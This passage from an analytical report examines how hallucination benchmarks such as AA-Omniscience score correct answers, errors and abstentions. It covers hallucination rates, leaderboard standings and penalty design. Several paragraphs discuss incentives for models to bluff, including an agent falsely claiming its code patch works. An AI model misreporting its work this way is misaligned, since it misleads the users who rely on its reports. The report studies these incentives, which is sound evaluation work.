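A model that abstains more when the prompt states a higher threshold may not have learned to do so from the reward. When Terven and colleagues raised the stated threshold from 0.65 to 0.85, the share of TriviaQA questions answered fell by 2.0 percentage points for a model trained with penalties that matched the threshold, and by 2.2 points for a model trained with the same prompts but a fixed penalty.

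### AA-Omniscience and its four grades

The testing company Artificial Analysis runs a benchmark with an error penalty of 1. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe its original 6,000 questions, which cover 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. An automated system wrote the questions from authoritative sources, and each has a short, exact answer. The models get no search tools. The prompt tells them to answer only if confident because abstaining is better than being wrong, but it doesn't state a threshold or penalty. The score is

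100 × (correct − wrong) / all questions.

A language model assigns one of four grades. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place:

- "24.8" is correct.
- "25" is partially correct, because it is accurate but not detailed enough.
- "28.0" is incorrect.
- "I'm not certain of the exact value" is not attempted.

A partially correct answer scores 0, the same as an abstention, so a model gains nothing by giving a vague answer instead of abstaining. If partial answers earned half a point, a model that could give only a rough figure would score higher by giving it than by abstaining. That could be the right incentive, because a rough figure is often useful (own remark).

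Hedging an answer doesn't change its grade. A response counts as "not attempted" only if it contains no answer, so "I think it's 28.0, but I'm not sure" would lose a full point, just like a confident error. If the hedged answer were right, it would earn full credit (own remark). Kalai and colleagues say that they kept their three categories simple on purpose, and that they would like evaluations to handle phrases such as "I would guess". Asking the model to report its confidence is one way to do this.

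A response may also list several possible answers. Since a correct response only has to contain the reference answer, a lenient grader might pass a list that includes it. To guard against this, the judge prompt for Humanity's Last Exam has the judge extract a single final answer first.

### The present standings

When AA-Omniscience launched in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above 0. Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8, although its accuracy was 36%, compared with 39% for GPT-5 and Grok 4. By this report's calculation, GPT-5 scored about −10 because it gave so many wrong answers. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that declined every question would have come fourth. The models below 0 had given more wrong answers than right ones, so this doesn't show that the penalty was too high. No model came close to declining every question, and even the most cautious attempted 42%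 of them.

Scores have since risen sharply. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page listed GPT-6 Astra first with 44. A new version in October removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. As of November 2026, the *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page lists Gemini 4 Carbon first with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Artificial Analysis also changed the grading model twice during the year, so small differences in scores between versions may not reflect changes in the models.

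Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Carbon differ in much the same way as models A and B. Fable gets 68% of the questions right and about 22% wrong, while Carbon gets about 59% right and 5% wrong. Fable scores higher when the penalty λ is below about 0.5, and Carbon scores higher above that. At λ = 3, Carbon would score about 0.45 per question and Fable about 0.02 (my arithmetic, from rounded figures).

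Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model doesn't get right. This measure can mislead too, because a model that knew nothing and always declined would get 0%. On the old questions, the small model MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%. On the new questions, Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, 4%, but is not among the top three on the overall score.

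The hallucination rate can rise when a model improves. Model B's rate is 140/440, or 32%. If it learned the answers to 200 of the questions it declines and still made the same 140 errors, its rate would rise to 140/240, or 58% (own arithmetic).

### What system cards and leaderboards have adopted

Kalai and colleagues credit the "net score" to Anthropic's 2026 safety report on Claude Opus 4.6, called a system card. The score has an error penalty of 1, as AA-Omniscience does, and Artificial Analysis now calls its own measure "net score" too.

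Penalties for errors are still a small part of Artificial Analysis' main ranking, the Intelligence Index. The company added AA-Omniscience to the index in January 2026, after the preprint by Kalai and colleagues but before their *Nature* article in April. In the November 2026 version, accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of the index and the hallucination rate 5%, up from 8% and 4% in June.

During 2026, the index dropped MMLU-Pro, GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam, all of which graded answers as right or wrong. But it grades their replacements in much the same way. A revised version of Humanity's Last Exam gives credit only for correct answers, and two tests of work in a computer terminal are graded pass or fail. This is one company's index, and other leaderboards may have changed more or less.

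Combining accuracy with the hallucination rate can also penalize correct answers. If Claude Fable 5.1 correctly answered another 1% of the questions, all of which it had previously declined, the increase in its accuracy would add 0.10 points to the index. But its hallucination rate would rise from about 69% to 71%, which would subtract 0.11 points, so its total would fall slightly. For Gemini 4 Carbon, which has a much lower hallucination rate, answering would raise the total whenever its chance of being right was above about 58% (own derivation from rounded figures). With the net score instead, this threshold would be 50% for every model.

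Some newer tests give bad work a score of zero. AutomationBench-AA, which tests office tasks across several applications, does this if the agent breaks a rule. Harvey LAB-AA, a legal test outside the index, does so if the work contains a serious hallucination. But an agent that completes nothing and admits it also gets zero, so the incentive to bluff remains (own remark).

AA-Briefcase, a test of long business projects, gives agents the option to abandon a task and explain why. The instructions allow this only if the task is impossible, not just difficult. An agent can therefore use this option to report an impossible task, but not to admit that it failed at a possible one.

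There is a case for not penalizing failed attempts in coding tests. Artificial Analysis (2025) argues in its launch article that models should never make up facts, but that attempts which might not work are useful in tasks such as coding new features. This fits the earlier example, where reliable tests expose a bad patch quickly and the threshold falls to about 0.17. But that threshold is still above zero, and an agent that falsely claims its patch works does more harm than one that submits the patch with a warning.

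### Tuning a model to one published penalty

If every leaderboard used λ = 1, developers would have a reason to train a model to answer whenever it was more than 50% likely to be right. Unlike memorizing the test questions, this training would produce the right behavior for any user whose own threshold is 50%, but other users need different thresholds.

Suppose a model estimates q exactly for each question, and q is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. The table shows my calculation of the model's average score if it uses the same threshold for every question.

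| Threshold the model uses | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.05 |

A leaderboard with a penalty of 1 would rank the first version well above the second, although a doctor who needs 90% confidence would be better off with the second. A model that adjusted to the stated penalty would get the better score in both columns, but on a leaderboard that used only the penalty of 1, it would score the same as the first version.

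Keeping some questions private can help detect memorization, but not tuning to the penalty, which is the same for public and private questions. On the new AA-Omniscience questions, 86 models scored almost the same on the two sets, with an average difference of 0.2 points. This suggests that they had gained little by memorizing the public questions.

A leaderboard could instead test each model at several stated penalties, including some that its developer didn't know in advance. Terven and colleagues did this on a small scale. They trained at thresholds of 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90 and ran their main tests at 0.65 and 0.85.

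Leaderboards should also publish the number of correct answers, errors and abstentions at each stated penalty. Readers can use the counts from a single run to calculate a score for any penalty, but they can't tell how the model would have behaved if the prompt had stated a different one (own remark).
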